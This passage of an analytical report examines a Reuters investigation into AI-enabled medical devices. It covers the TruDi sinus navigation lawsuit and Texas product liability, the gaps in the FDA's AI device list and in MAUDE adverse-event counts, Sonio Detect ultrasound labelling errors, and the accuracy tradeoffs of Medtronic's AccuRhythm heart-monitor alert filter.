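Dean began consulting for Acclarent in 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees from the company through 2024, according to Reuters, which used the federal Open Payments database. At least $135,000 of that related to TruDi.

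Integra told Reuters that Dean is no longer a TruDi consultant and that payments to him after it bought Acclarent were for meals. A lawyer for Dean said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the ongoing litigation.

Device companies often pay surgeons to test products, train other surgeons and suggest improvements. The fees are therefore not evidence that Dean did anything wrong, but they do give him a financial connection to a product he used on patients. The public database cannot show whether the payments affected his choice of equipment, or whether he told Fernihough about them before her operation.

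The fees make the alleged warning more plausible, because a company planning to add AI to TruDi would naturally ask a surgeon it was already paying for advice. Any emails, invoices or feedback forms from his consulting work could show what he told Acclarent and when. In court, Acclarent could cite the payments to argue that he knew the system well enough to notice a bad reading, and Fernihough could cite them to argue that he had a reason to play down its faults until he risked being blamed himself.

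Dean is not among the defendants Reuters describes. If Fernihough lives in Texas, the reason may be procedural. A federal court can usually hear a claim under state law only if no defendant is from the plaintiff's state, so adding a Texas surgeon would probably have kept the case out of federal court.

Dean performed both operations with TruDi, so Acclarent will probably point to the surgeon as the common factor in the two strokes, and Fernihough to the device. Both arguments are weak without figures for how many operations Dean did with and without TruDi, and how often he worked in the sphenoid sinus, which is next to the carotid arteries. As a paid consultant, Dean may have used TruDi far more than most surgeons, which would make any rare accident involving it more likely to happen to one of his patients.

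Fernihough may also want to tell the jury about Ralph's stroke. Federal courts in Texas generally admit an earlier accident as proof of a defect only if it happened in substantially similar circumstances. They are less strict when a plaintiff uses it to show that the company had been warned, but that would depend on when Acclarent learned of Ralph's stroke. Ralph did not ask a court for permission to question the company until August 2023, three months after Fernihough's operation. To have known before the operation, Acclarent would have had to learn of the stroke from Dean, the hospital or its own staff.

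### Whether Acclarent only distributed TruDi

Acclarent denies Fernihough's allegations and, as in Ralph's case, says that it only distributed TruDi. It could win on that defence even if TruDi was defective. Integra makes a different argument, that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any alleged injury.

The FDA's clearance records partly support the distributor claim. Biosense Webster, then Acclarent's sister company, submitted the application for version 2, the version probably used in both operations.

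The record for version 3 is more mixed. The FDA addressed its letter of 21 July 2023 to Acclarent, in care of a regulatory manager at Biosense Webster's Israeli company. The copy of the attached summary on Innolitics names Biosense Webster as the applicant and the same manager as the author. But it is on Acclarent's letterhead and lists an Acclarent regulatory specialist as the contact person. Both companies give the same street address in Irvine, California.

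So the two companies worked closely on the paperwork, and Biosense Webster seems to have done much of it. That doesn't show who designed the product, because a company can apply for clearance to sell a device that others designed or manufactured. The letter is also dated after Fernihough's surgery. Contracts, design files and the employment records of the people who wrote the software would be much better evidence.

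Texas law generally protects companies that only sold a product, but some of Fernihough's allegations would closely fit the exceptions if she proved them. The table lists the most relevant ones.

| When a seller can still be liable | How it could apply to Acclarent |
|---|---|
| It took part in the product's design | Acclarent allegedly decided to add AI and set an accuracy goal |
| It actually knew of the defect when it supplied the product | Dean allegedly warned the company about unresolved issues |
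| It made a false factual statement about the product that the patient relied on in obtaining or using it | Acclarent advertised TruDi's accuracy and its AI, but Fernihough would have to show that she herself relied on such a statement |
| It controlled an inadequate warning or instruction | Acclarent published TruDi's manuals |
| No court in Texas has authority over the manufacturer | The real manufacturer might be a foreign company |

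Each exception has further conditions. For example, the company's part in the design must be connected to the injury, and a general advertising claim may be too vague to count as a factual statement. Still, a company that set the accuracy goal for new software would struggle to argue that it only distributed the product. Proving the 80% allegation could therefore help Fernihough against this defence, even if 80% was a reasonable goal.

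She has some protection even if Acclarent's claim is true, because she also sued several manufacturers. The defence could then shift liability to another company without ending the case. Texas generally requires manufacturers to cover an innocent seller's losses in such lawsuits, so Acclarent might also be able to recover its legal costs.

### What she would have to prove

A federal court hearing this kind of case applies Texas law to the claims and federal rules to the procedure. To win on a design defect, a plaintiff normally has to prove three things:

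1. The design made the product unreasonably dangerous, taking its usefulness into account.
2. A safer alternative design existed.
3. The defect was a producing cause of the injury, meaning that it was a substantial factor and that the injury would not have happened without it.

The alternative must be one that would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk without making the product much less useful. It must also have been technically and economically feasible when the product left the manufacturer. The Texas statute containing this definition exempts medical devices, but courts have applied a similar requirement to them under older case law.

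TruDi's pre-AI software clearly meets the feasibility test, because Acclarent had already sold it. Acclarent could object that navigation without AI is a different product, not an alternative design. Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary DePuy similarly argued that hip implants with a plastic lining were a different product from metal-on-metal ones, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas rejected that argument in 2018.

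It would be harder to show that the older software would have prevented this injury. If TruSeg failed to mark the artery, the older version would not have marked it automatically either. Fernihough would then have to argue that the new feature gave Dean false confidence, or that he would have marked the artery by hand if he had not expected the software to do it. If a bad registration misplaced the icon, comparing the two versions would help her no more than it would help Ralph.

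A better alternative might be the same AI software with a safeguard, such as requiring the surgeon to confirm the outline of the carotid artery before the system gives alerts. An engineer would have to show that this was practical in 2021 and would probably have changed what happened in the operation.

Fernihough will almost certainly need more than one expert. A surgeon or radiologist would have to explain which instrument damaged the artery and where, and whether the damage could have happened even with accurate navigation. That expert should also check her scan for gaps in the bone over the artery. A software engineer would have to identify the defect and connect it to what Dean saw.

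Under the federal rule on expert evidence, a judge can admit an expert's opinion only if it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. The judge would probably exclude an engineer who said only that machine learning makes mistakes, but would be much more likely to admit one who ran Fernihough's scan through the same software and found that it drew the artery in the wrong place. Even then, the jury would need evidence that Dean relied on that outline.

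Fernihough could also look for a manufacturing defect, which means that a particular unit did not match its specifications. A miscalibrated TruDi instrument would qualify. She would not have to propose a safer design, and the claim might be easier to prove than one about AI, but she would need evidence that Dean used a faulty instrument. In a case over pelvic mesh implanted in Lubbock, Texas, a patient combined manufacturing, warning and design claims, according to a ruling posted by the law firm Mitchell Williams.

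Even if preemption does not block Fernihough's claims, Acclarent could still use FDA clearance in its defense. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if a federal agency approved the product after fully considering its risks and benefits, though a plaintiff can rebut this. Fernihough has a good reply, because 510(k) clearance mainly compares a device with an older one, and no public summary shows that the FDA assessed TruSeg before its launch.

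An early ruling may narrow Fernihough's case without deciding whether TruDi was defective. In *Riddley v. CooperSurgical*, the case over surgically implanted clips, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed some claims but gave the patient a chance to rewrite them. It let others proceed, including failure to warn, negligence and gross negligence. Fernihough's suit is in the same district, and a similar partial dismissal would provide little evidence about the AI.

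### The sealed evidence and the state of the case

A protective order prevented Reuters from reviewing the material Fernihough submitted to support her claims. The existence of this material makes her allegations only slightly more credible, because nobody outside the case can check whether it supports them. The document behind the 80% figure, if there is one, could be a detailed test plan or a single line in a presentation.

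The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' standard *Protective Order*, which is not the order in this case, covers documents, written answers and deposition videos that a party marks as confidential. It also applies to people outside the lawsuit who receive a subpoena, as Dean might. Under an order like this, a company can keep a document out of public view without a judge first deciding that it contains a trade secret.

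Evidence is harder to keep secret once a judge relies on it. In *Binh Hoa Le v. Exeter Finance* (2021), the federal appeals court for the region criticized judges for sealing court records too readily and said they must weigh the public's right of access. The test results for TruSeg could therefore become public if the parties argue over them in a motion or at trial. A settlement before then would probably leave them sealed.

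Reuters reported in February 2026 that the case, *Fernihough v. Acclarent, Inc. et al*, was still under way. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, created in June 2026, mentions no ruling, trial date or settlement, but it relies mainly on press reports. The case's current status is unclear.

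## The 1,401 reports on AI-enabled devices

Reuters also counted safety reports on all the devices the FDA lists as using AI. It found at least 1,401 filed between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

A count like this combines two public sources, the FDA's list of 1,357 AI-enabled devices and the reports in MAUDE. Each entry on the list gives a device's name, company and submission number, so a researcher can match it to reports by number or by name. Matching by number ties a report to one authorization, but it misses reports in which the filer omitted the number or gave an older one. Matching by name catches more of these, but it can also include reports on older versions of a product without AI. Reuters does not explain which method it used.

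Each entry is an authorization, and one product can have many. Philips's EPIQ ultrasound system appears at least 15 times because the company obtained a new clearance each time it made certain changes. The number of different products is therefore well below 1,357.

The 1,401 reports average about 24 a month. About one in 7,000 of the FDA's device reports concerned a listed AI device, which seems low for a list that includes whole CT and MRI scanners. Reuters may have matched reports to the list narrowly, or many filers may have left out details needed for a match.

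Reuters describes a rising number of injury claims but gives only one total for the whole period. Some rise would be expected because the number of AI devices grew quickly. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of the FDA's file, counts 346 authorizations by the end of 2020 and 1,433 by the end of 2025. If each device had drawn reports at a constant rate, the yearly number of reports would have roughly quadrupled without any device becoming less safe.

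### How a device gets onto the FDA's list

The FDA searches its public summaries for AI-related terms from its glossary of digital health and AI, and it also uses the devices' classifications. If a manufacturer describes its software only as "automatic" or "advanced", the search can miss the device.

The FDA acknowledges that the summaries leave out most of the information that an application may contain. *FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026) reports that they are also hard to work with, because the FDA's databases offer only limited data fields and summary PDFs that users cannot search. Kavishwar and Lotter built a search engine for AI devices to address this.

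The search also misses a device when its manufacturer adds AI to it without a new submission, because the FDA then publishes no new summary. The FDA compiled an earlier version of the list, with 950 devices, partly from materials that manufacturers had published, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. This partly addressed the problem.

Other devices reach the list late. The list had 691 entries on 19 October 2023, but the September 2026 version contains 807 decisions dated on or before that day, by IntuitionLabs' count. About one in seven of those devices was therefore missing from the 2023 list. Updates have also been irregular. The FDA made none between September 2024 and July 2025, when the list reached 1,247 devices, according to *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025). Lenz advises readers to check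 other sources if they cannot find a product on the list.

The FDA announced the most recent update to its list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026 in *CDRH New*, a log of changes to its device pages. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in that version, 257 more than in the one Reuters used. The latest decision in it dates from 29 June 2026.

### TruDi is missing from the list

TruDi is not in a version of the list that ends with decisions from 29 September 2025. Reuters probably used this version, because the FDA's update came almost a month after the investigation, on 4 March 2026 according to MedTech Dive.

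Neither TruDi nor Acclarent appears in any of the list's entries going back to July 2016, almost two years before TruDi went on sale. The FDA cleared the second version of TruDi (K192397) on 30 January 2020, but the list has no entries between 24 January (Philips's MRCAT brain) and 7 February (an ultrasound program called Caption Guidance). The FDA cleared the third version (K231862) on 21 July 2023. The list has three entries for that date: a brain-imaging program called OptimMRI, an Apple feature that detects irregular heart rhythms, and a Brainlab system for navigating brain surgery.

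The FDA's method would produce this result, since neither clearance summary mentions machine learning. Acclarent announced the AI features in 2021, so the agency could have found them when it was still using manufacturers' materials, but it evidently did not add the product.

The list includes two devices closely related to TruDi. One is Brainlab's ENT EM, a competing navigation system that the FDA cleared in April 2023. The other is version 8.0 of CARTO 3, a heart-mapping system made by Biosense Webster, which supplied TruDi's tracking technology. A hospital using the list to find ear, nose and throat navigation systems that contained AI would have found Brainlab's but not TruDi, which Acclarent had advertised as the first such system.

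If Reuters counted only reports that matched the FDA's list, its 1,401 reports do not include those on TruDi. Adding the TruDi reports since the AI launch would bring the total to at least 1,501. Reuters could also have added TruDi by hand, but its article does not make clear whether it did. The FDA may have since added TruDi to the list, because each update includes some older authorizations.

The count of 1,401 reports is an incomplete measure of AI's safety record because it probably excludes TruDi, the device with the most serious allegations in the article. It would also exclude any other product whose summary does not describe its AI.

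### What the 115 reports include and miss

At most 1,286 of the reports do not mention software, algorithms or programming. They could concern a broken cable, a flat battery, a dark screen, an overheated probe or a user who pressed the wrong button. A report that a listed MRI scanner burned a patient's skin, for example, would count towards the 1,401.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 listed devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, combining MAUDE reports with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found at least one report or notice for 77 of the devices. A device could have several kinds of problem. Software problems affected 38 devices, problems with how people used the device 31, and unexpected output 26. Mechanical problems affected 18, electrical problems 11 and temperature problems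 10.

Software problems thus affected about half of the devices with any record, but accounted for only 8% of the reports in Reuters's count. Both figures can be right because a device needs only one software report to be among the 38, while a weak cable on a popular scanner can lead to hundreds of reports. Ren and colleagues also counted European notices, which companies issue when they correct a fault. These notices are more likely than hospital complaints to concern software updates.

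The 115 reports may not all concern AI either. For example, a program might crash when a nurse enters a long surname, which is a software problem that doesn't involve a trained model.

Some reports could describe an AI error without using the words that Reuters looked for. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 319 reports on a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes. Most described misidentifications. A laboratory worker could report that the machine had mistaken one bacterium for another without mentioning software, and a keyword search would miss it. Even a careful reader might not know how to classify such a report, because many of the errors seem to come from gaps in the library of known microbes that the system compares each sample with.

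Other errors never lead to a report because nobody notices them. If a program overlooks a tumour on a scan, nothing unusual appears on the screen. The patient may get the diagnosis a year later, and the doctor may never go back to the first scan. Such errors come to light mainly when someone repeats the test. In one case from January 2019, a patient got a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans, but later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result had been wrong. The mistake would have looked like an AI failure if HeartFlow had not investigated and attributed it to one of its human analysts.

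Some faults can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be sound, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if the program gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, since about 80 should have it. A doctor who sees one patient at a time could not detect this, and MAUDE accepts reports only on individual events.

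Doctors may also stop using a poor program without complaining. If software meant to put urgent patients first keeps choosing the wrong ones, staff can ignore its rankings. They then have no injury to report, and the manufacturer may never learn of the problem. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a 2024 plan for a review of such reports, lists more ordinary reasons for not reporting harm, including not recognizing that a device contributed to it, not knowing how to report it, and working in a place where people rarely report anything.

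The number of AI failures among the 1,401 reports could therefore be higher or lower than 115, and someone should read those 115 reports in full.

### What researchers have found in MAUDE

Several research teams have counted reports on AI devices, and their totals differ because they start with different sets of devices and match reports to them in different ways.

| Analysis | Devices examined | Devices with at least one MAUDE report | Reports | Share involving injury or death |
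|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,357 entries | Dozens | At least 1,401 | Not published |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | Not published; 20 device types | 943 | 9.1% |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | 36 (5.2%) | 489 | 6.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 52 (5.8%) | Not published | Not published |

Babic and colleagues started with the FDA's 510(k) files and a commercial database, and covered reports from 2010 to 2023. Ren and colleagues started with the FDA's list and searched by manufacturer and device name for reports published up to August 2024. Despite these differences, the last two analyses in the table both found no reports for around 95% of AI devices. Some of those devices probably work well, while others may have few users or make kinds of mistakes that nobody reports. Ren and colleagues found 25 devices with European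 safety notices but no MAUDE report, so a device with no reports in the US database may still have had known problems.

Two products, the bioMérieux system and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%) in the data from Babic and colleagues. The same share of Reuters's total would be about 880 of 1,401 reports. Reuters has not published a breakdown by product, so readers cannot tell whether its figure reflects a broad problem with AI devices or problems with a few of them.

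Babic and colleagues report an even higher concentration, stating that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. Their own breakdown by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device, contradicts this. The four largest codes contain 776 reports, so four devices can account for no more than 82%. They conclude that reports on AI devices are unusually concentrated because their figure for devices without AI is about 85%, but a figure of 82% or less for AI devices does not support that conclusion.

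A large number of reports is also poor evidence that a product is dangerous. Many of the glucose monitor reports described mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. Only two reports involved the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. Neither failure led to a severe outcome, though a similar one could kill someone.

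About 91% of the reports in this study were of malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI, so injuries and deaths made up a much smaller share of the AI reports. This may be partly because radiology accounts for roughly three-quarters of the FDA's list, and a program that analyses an image does not directly injure patients. It can contribute to a wrong diagnosis, but the harm may become apparent only months later, when few people would connect it with the program. TruDi is different because a surgeon acts on its display within seconds. About one in ten of its later reports involved an injury, close to the 9% in this study.

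The labels for harm are unreliable too. Of the 86 reports of injury or death, 44 concerned the glucose monitor, including both deaths. In one, a husband called to report that his wife had died but said she had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. In the other, the caller later made clear that the death was unrelated to the device. Counting by label alone would have given two deaths associated with AI devices, neither of which was evidence of an AI failure.

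Babic and colleagues cite an earlier study by Correia and colleagues of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors, and the way people applied AI devices in practice, were particularly likely to cause harm. The later study also found that many reports coded as algorithm malfunctions actually described mistakes by technicians or analysts. Manufacturers can still be partly responsible, since a confusing display can cause a user's mistake. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that expresses a patient's risk as log odds, a scale that most people have trouble converting into a percentage. A doctor could misread a correct result, and the records would show no malfunction.

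### What a report form would need to record

The table lists what a form would have to record about an AI device before counts like these could help determine cause.

| Information | Why an investigator would need it |
|---|---|
| Exact software version | To tell whether the event came before or after an update |
| Whether the AI feature was running | To rule out the AI's output as a cause if it was off |
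| The AI's output, and the scan or signal it used | To check the output and run the same software again |
| What the user saw and did next | To find out whether the output affected the patient's care |
| The correct answer, and how staff learned it | To separate an AI error from a disagreement between doctors |
| Relevant facts about the patient | To find groups for whom the software works badly |

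The first two items alone would make the TruDi figures far more informative, because they would divide the later reports into three groups: those from hospitals still running the old software, those from operations with TruSeg and TruPath both off, and those from operations with at least one of them on. If nearly all the reports fell into the first two groups, the AI features could explain very few of them. If most fell into the third, that would not show that the features had caused anything, because surgeons might use them in most operations.

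Adding boxes to the form does not ensure that they will be filled in, since existing ones are often left blank. The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. Manufacturers often tried to find out more and failed. In one case, a user of the glucose monitor refused to go through the problem with DarioHealth's staff.

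Technical details would be more reliable if the device supplied them, since a nurse cannot be expected to remember which software version was on a workstation three weeks earlier. Software can record its version number and which features were running, and a hospital could attach that record to a complaint. The scans contain medical information and would need protection, but a manufacturer could keep them for investigators while the public report contained only the version and settings.

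Babic and colleagues suggest changes that go beyond individual reports. Manufacturers would tell the FDA every three months if they had significantly changed a model's training data or if hospitals had started using it under different conditions. These updates would help regulators look for three kinds of fault:

- *Concept drift*, in which the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes, so that what the model learned no longer holds.
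- *Covariate shift*, in which the mix of patients changes. A model trained on younger, obese men might do badly with older, thinner ones, for example.
- *Instability*, in which similar patients get very different results. A skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin might wrongly flag harmless moles on pale people.

Regular updates would be better than MAUDE for reporting such faults, because a company can detect them only by comparing patients. But the proposal depends on manufacturers to look for problems in their own products and disclose them. A company may also not know that a hospital's patients have changed.

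The same paper proposes that independent investigators examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would prevent mistakes like the two mislabelled deaths, but a proper investigation can easily take longer than the 30-day reporting limit. The FDA could get most of the benefit by requiring a prompt first report and a corrected one after the investigation.

The agency is considering how to monitor some AI products after they go on sale. In a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text or images, the FDA (2026) described several approaches that would depend on a device's risk and asked for comments by 19 October 2026. The paper sets no requirements, and any rules that followed from it might not apply to a program like TruSeg, which labels a scan and does not generate anything new.

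## The fetal ultrasound and heart monitor reports

The full headline of the Reuters article also includes the phrase "misidentified body parts". This refers to fetal body parts in a complaint about Sonio Detect, a program that checks prenatal ultrasound images and has no role in surgery. According to the adverse-event report that Reuters quotes, the program's AI "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The report mentions no harm to a patient.

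The article dates this report to June 2025 in its text but to June 2022 in a highlighted quotation. The later date is almost certainly right, because in June 2022 the company had not yet applied to sell Sonio Detect in the United States. The first version's clearance number is K230365, in which "23" is the year the FDA received the application.

### What Sonio Detect does

In a prenatal examination, a sonographer collects a set of standard images called views, such as a section through the heart that shows all four chambers. Sonio Detect checks that the set is complete. The ultrasound machine sends each image to Sonio's servers, where the software identifies the view and looks for the structures that should be in it. It then files the image under that view and highlights in yellow anything it could not confirm. The sonographer can overrule the software at any time by moving an image to another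 view or changing the result of a check.

If the program fails to detect a clearly visible structure, such as a heart valve, the sonographer sees a yellow warning and loses a few seconds. If it detects a structure that is not in the image, no warning appears, and the sonographer may finish the examination without a usable image of that structure.

Sonio tested the second version on 36,769 images that it had not used in development. The table gives some results from the company's summary, which the FDA (2024) published with its clearance letter. Sensitivity is the share of present items that the program found, and specificity is the share of absent items that it treated as absent.

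| What the program had to find | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 views, first trimester | 91.4% | Not given |
| 18 views, later in pregnancy | 93.7% | Not given |
| 6 heart and chest structures, first trimester | 86.1% | 93.8% |
| 21 heart and chest structures, later | 91.9% | 97.6% |
| 8 brain structures, later | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| 4 structures around the placenta, later | 96.7% | 85.6% |

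An earlier Sonio study, which Contemporary OB/GYN (2025) summarizes, compared the company's algorithm with experts on 17,169 images. It found similar results for the heart but a lower sensitivity, 85.2%, for six brain structures.

At these rates, users should expect regular mistakes. If a sonographer takes one image of each of the 18 later views, and the program has a 93.7% chance of recognizing each one, it will fail on about one image per examination. If the failures were independent, it would get all 18 right in only 31% of examinations. A sonographer who complained about wrong labels could therefore have been describing the program's normal performance, a new fault in an update, or unusually poor results on one clinic's images. The passage Reuters quotes does not give the number of errors, the software version, the stage of pregnancy or the make of ultrasound machine. The make matters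 because Sonio validated the program only on machines from GE, Canon, Philips and Samsung.

Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything about it. The first claim would be hard to reconcile with a mandatory report from Sonio itself, because a manufacturer must report a harmless malfunction only if it could contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The report's blunt wording suggests instead that a user wrote to the FDA voluntarily, in which case Sonio need not have judged the malfunction potentially dangerous.

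The FDA cleared a third version on 16 March 2026, five weeks after the Reuters article. The clearance does not show whether the agency looked into the complaint or whether the new version fixed the reported problem.

### How Medtronic's heart monitors filter alerts

Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. The monitors, from the LINQ series, are about a third of the size of an AAA battery. Doctors insert them under the skin, mostly in people with unexplained fainting or strokes, to record the heart's electrical activity for years. The monitors do not treat the heart, so a missed event can harm a patient only by delaying a diagnosis.

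Two pieces of software determine whether a doctor hears about an event. The first, in the implant, looks for suspicious patterns in the timing of heartbeats. According to *A Large, Real-World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions*, it normally records a pause if the heart stops for at least three seconds, and atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, if it lasts at least two minutes. These rules cause many false alarms because a few extra beats can look like AF and a weak signal can look like a pause.

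The second is AccuRhythm AI, a set of neural networks that runs on Medtronic's servers. Medtronic trained it on more than a million expert-labelled recordings. When the implant sends an AF or pause episode, AccuRhythm classifies it as false or as "true or indeterminate", and clinic staff see only the second group. The filter can therefore hide a real event that the implant detected, but it cannot find one that the implant missed.

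The FDA cleared the filter in June 2021 under an earlier name, Zelda AI. According to Innolitics' *LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor, Zelda AI ECG Classification System*, the implant itself did not change. Medtronic could therefore add the AI remotely for people who already had a monitor.

AF lasting more than an hour, infrequent pauses, and events that coincide with symptoms all bypass the filter, according to *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026). These exceptions keep the events a doctor would least want to lose, such as the single long pause that explains why a patient fainted.

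### How well the filter works

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the filter on 1,856 AF episodes and 2,766 pauses that LINQ II implants had detected. Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* gives the results for the older Reveal LINQ.

| Monitor and type of alert | False alerts removed | True alerts kept |
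|---|---|---|
| LINQ II, AF | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| LINQ II, pause | 97.4% | 100% |
| Reveal LINQ, AF | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Reveal LINQ, pause | 78.4% | 99.9% |

The 100% means that the filter discarded no true pauses in the test, but it could still discard some in future. If 500 of the 2,766 pauses were real, for example, a filter that discards one true pause in 200 would have about an 8% chance of a perfect score. The percentages also cover only events that the implant had already caught, so they don't measure the share of all abnormal rhythms that reach a doctor.

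The filter removes fewer alerts in practice than these figures might suggest, partly because clinics also get alerts that it does not filter. A study at 26 US centres found that it cut alerts from LINQ II monitors by 20%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. In Scotland, Alexander and colleagues found that it suppressed 1,007 of 3,516 potential alerts (29%) among 445 patients. They did not assess what happened to the patients afterwards, so their study cannot show whether any of the 1,007 should have reached a doctor. The paper also describes a full year of data after the switch-on on 25 May 2025, but it came out only 11 months after that date. This casts doubt on its before-and-after comparison but does not affect the 29%.

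### What a small percentage means across many patients

Suppose that 10,000 people have a LINQ II, and that each implant sends ten false AF alerts and two true ones a year. The first number is realistic, since Medtronic (2023) reported that about one false AF or pause alert per patient per year remained after the filter had removed 91% of them. The second is an assumption. With the published rates for AF, and ignoring the bypass rules, a year would look like this:

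| | False AF alerts | True AF alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by the implants | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Removed by the filter | 88,200 | 160 |
| Seen by staff | 11,800 | 19,840 |

Filtering raises the share of true alerts from one in six to nearly two in three. Katapadi and colleagues use an estimate of 11.3 minutes of staff time for each alert that needs no action, so the clinics would save about 16,600 hours, or roughly nine full-time jobs. But the filter would also hide 160 real episodes from staff, or 360 with the Reveal LINQ's rate of 98.2%.

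The effect of losing those 160 alerts depends on how they are spread across patients. If the filter's mistakes are random, nearly every patient who loses one alert still has the other, so the doctor still finds the AF. But a filter that misreads one person's unusual heart signal may misread it every time. In the worst case, the 160 alerts belong to 80 patients who lose both of theirs, and their doctors see no AF. Both cases give the same figure for true alerts kept, but they differ in the number of patients who lost every true alert.

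The fair comparison is between the filter and tired staff, who also miss true alerts. Without the filter, staff would have to pick 20,000 true alerts out of 120,000. If they overlooked 1% of the true ones, they would miss 200, which is more than the filter discards. Staff would also overlook some of the true alerts that get through the filter, though perhaps fewer because they have less to read. Neither Katapadi and colleagues nor Alexander and colleagues measured how many true alerts staff overlook, so their studies show that the filter saves work, but not whether patients do better or worse with it.

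Developers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by moving a threshold. If the program requires a high probability that an episode is false before hiding it, it hides fewer real events but leaves more false alarms. Better training can reduce both kinds of error. The second release of AccuRhythm, in July 2023, raised the share of false AF alerts it removed from 74.1% to 88.2% while keeping 99% of the true ones.

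*Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (Crespin, Rosier and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar tradeoff for a competing filter from the monitoring company Implicity. In a test on episodes that specialists then reviewed, the filter removed 215 of 283 false alarms and kept 509 of 516 true events. It lost one true event for every 31 false alarms removed. In the LINQ II example the ratio is one to about 550, mainly because the example assumes far more false alarms. The two programs lose similar shares of true events, 1.4% for Implicity's and 0.8% in the LINQ II example.

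Clinics can also miss more true events when they use several filters in sequence. Some pay outside companies that use their own software to screen the alerts left after AccuRhythm's filtering. Three filters that each keep 99% of true events would together keep about 97% if their mistakes were independent. Katapadi and colleagues, two of whom work for Medtronic, warn that too many filters could reduce sensitivity.

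### Medtronic's account of the 16 reports

Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. The company attributed some of the others to data display problems, not to the AI, and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each.

Those explanations are plausible, because an event can disappear in several places between the heart and the doctor.

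| Where the event is lost | What could happen | Would AccuRhythm be at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | It does not recognize the event | No |
| Transmission | The monitor loses its connection, as happened at times to 104 of the 445 Scottish patients | No |
| Filter | It marks a real event as false | Yes |
| Clinic's screen | The system fails to show an event that passed the filter | No |
| Staff | Someone overlooks the event or misreads the settings | No |

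A recall that Medtronic began in May 2021, before the AI filter was in use, is a documented example of the first row. A partial electrical reset could stop LINQ II monitors detecting pauses and slow rhythms while they still appeared to be switched on. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic LINQ II* (2021) attributes the fault to software design. Medtronic estimated that it had affected 0.21% of the monitors, or about 46 if that share applies to all 21,685 in the recall. The company could not correct monitors already in patients at the time, and did not tell customers of a software update until August 2023. A patient could therefore have had an AI-assisted monitor that missed a pause for reasons unrelated to AI.

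Medtronic said the device missed one event, but did not specify whether the implant failed to detect it or AccuRhythm discarded it. Its term "data display" is also vague, because a doctor sees the same blank space whether the filter hid an episode or the website failed to load it. Medtronic could clarify this by publishing, for each of the 16 cases, whether the implant recorded the event and how the filter classified it.

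Even if only one of the 16 was a true miss, that would not show how often the filter fails. Medtronic's 2023 analysis covered 16,301 patients. If each patient had two true AF alerts a year and the filter suppressed 0.8% of them, it would hide about 260 real episodes a year in that group alone. Hardly any would be reported, because doctors would rarely find out about them. Medtronic's safety statement, *LINQ II ICM ISW*, warns that the system may wrongly judge a true episode to be false and suppress it.

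### Tracing an error to the AI

The AI's role is easier to establish in these cases than in the TruDi operations. The complaint about Sonio Detect concerns the labels that its trained software produces. An investigator could run the same image through the same version of the software and ask an expert whether the labels are right. Most TruDi complaints are about an instrument's position, which the system may have calculated without machine learning.

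The heart monitor reports fall in between. They describe something that did not appear, and only one of the steps that could have lost it uses AccuRhythm. But if Medtronic keeps the original recording and AccuRhythm's filtering decision, a cardiologist could look at both and determine in most cases whether AccuRhythm was responsible.

A sonographer can see the ultrasound image and correct a wrong label immediately, but if AccuRhythm wrongly hides an episode, a doctor cannot correct the error without knowing that the episode exists. A lack of complaints is therefore much weaker evidence that the AI is working well for the heart monitor than for the ultrasound.

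## How AI devices reach the US market without trials on patients

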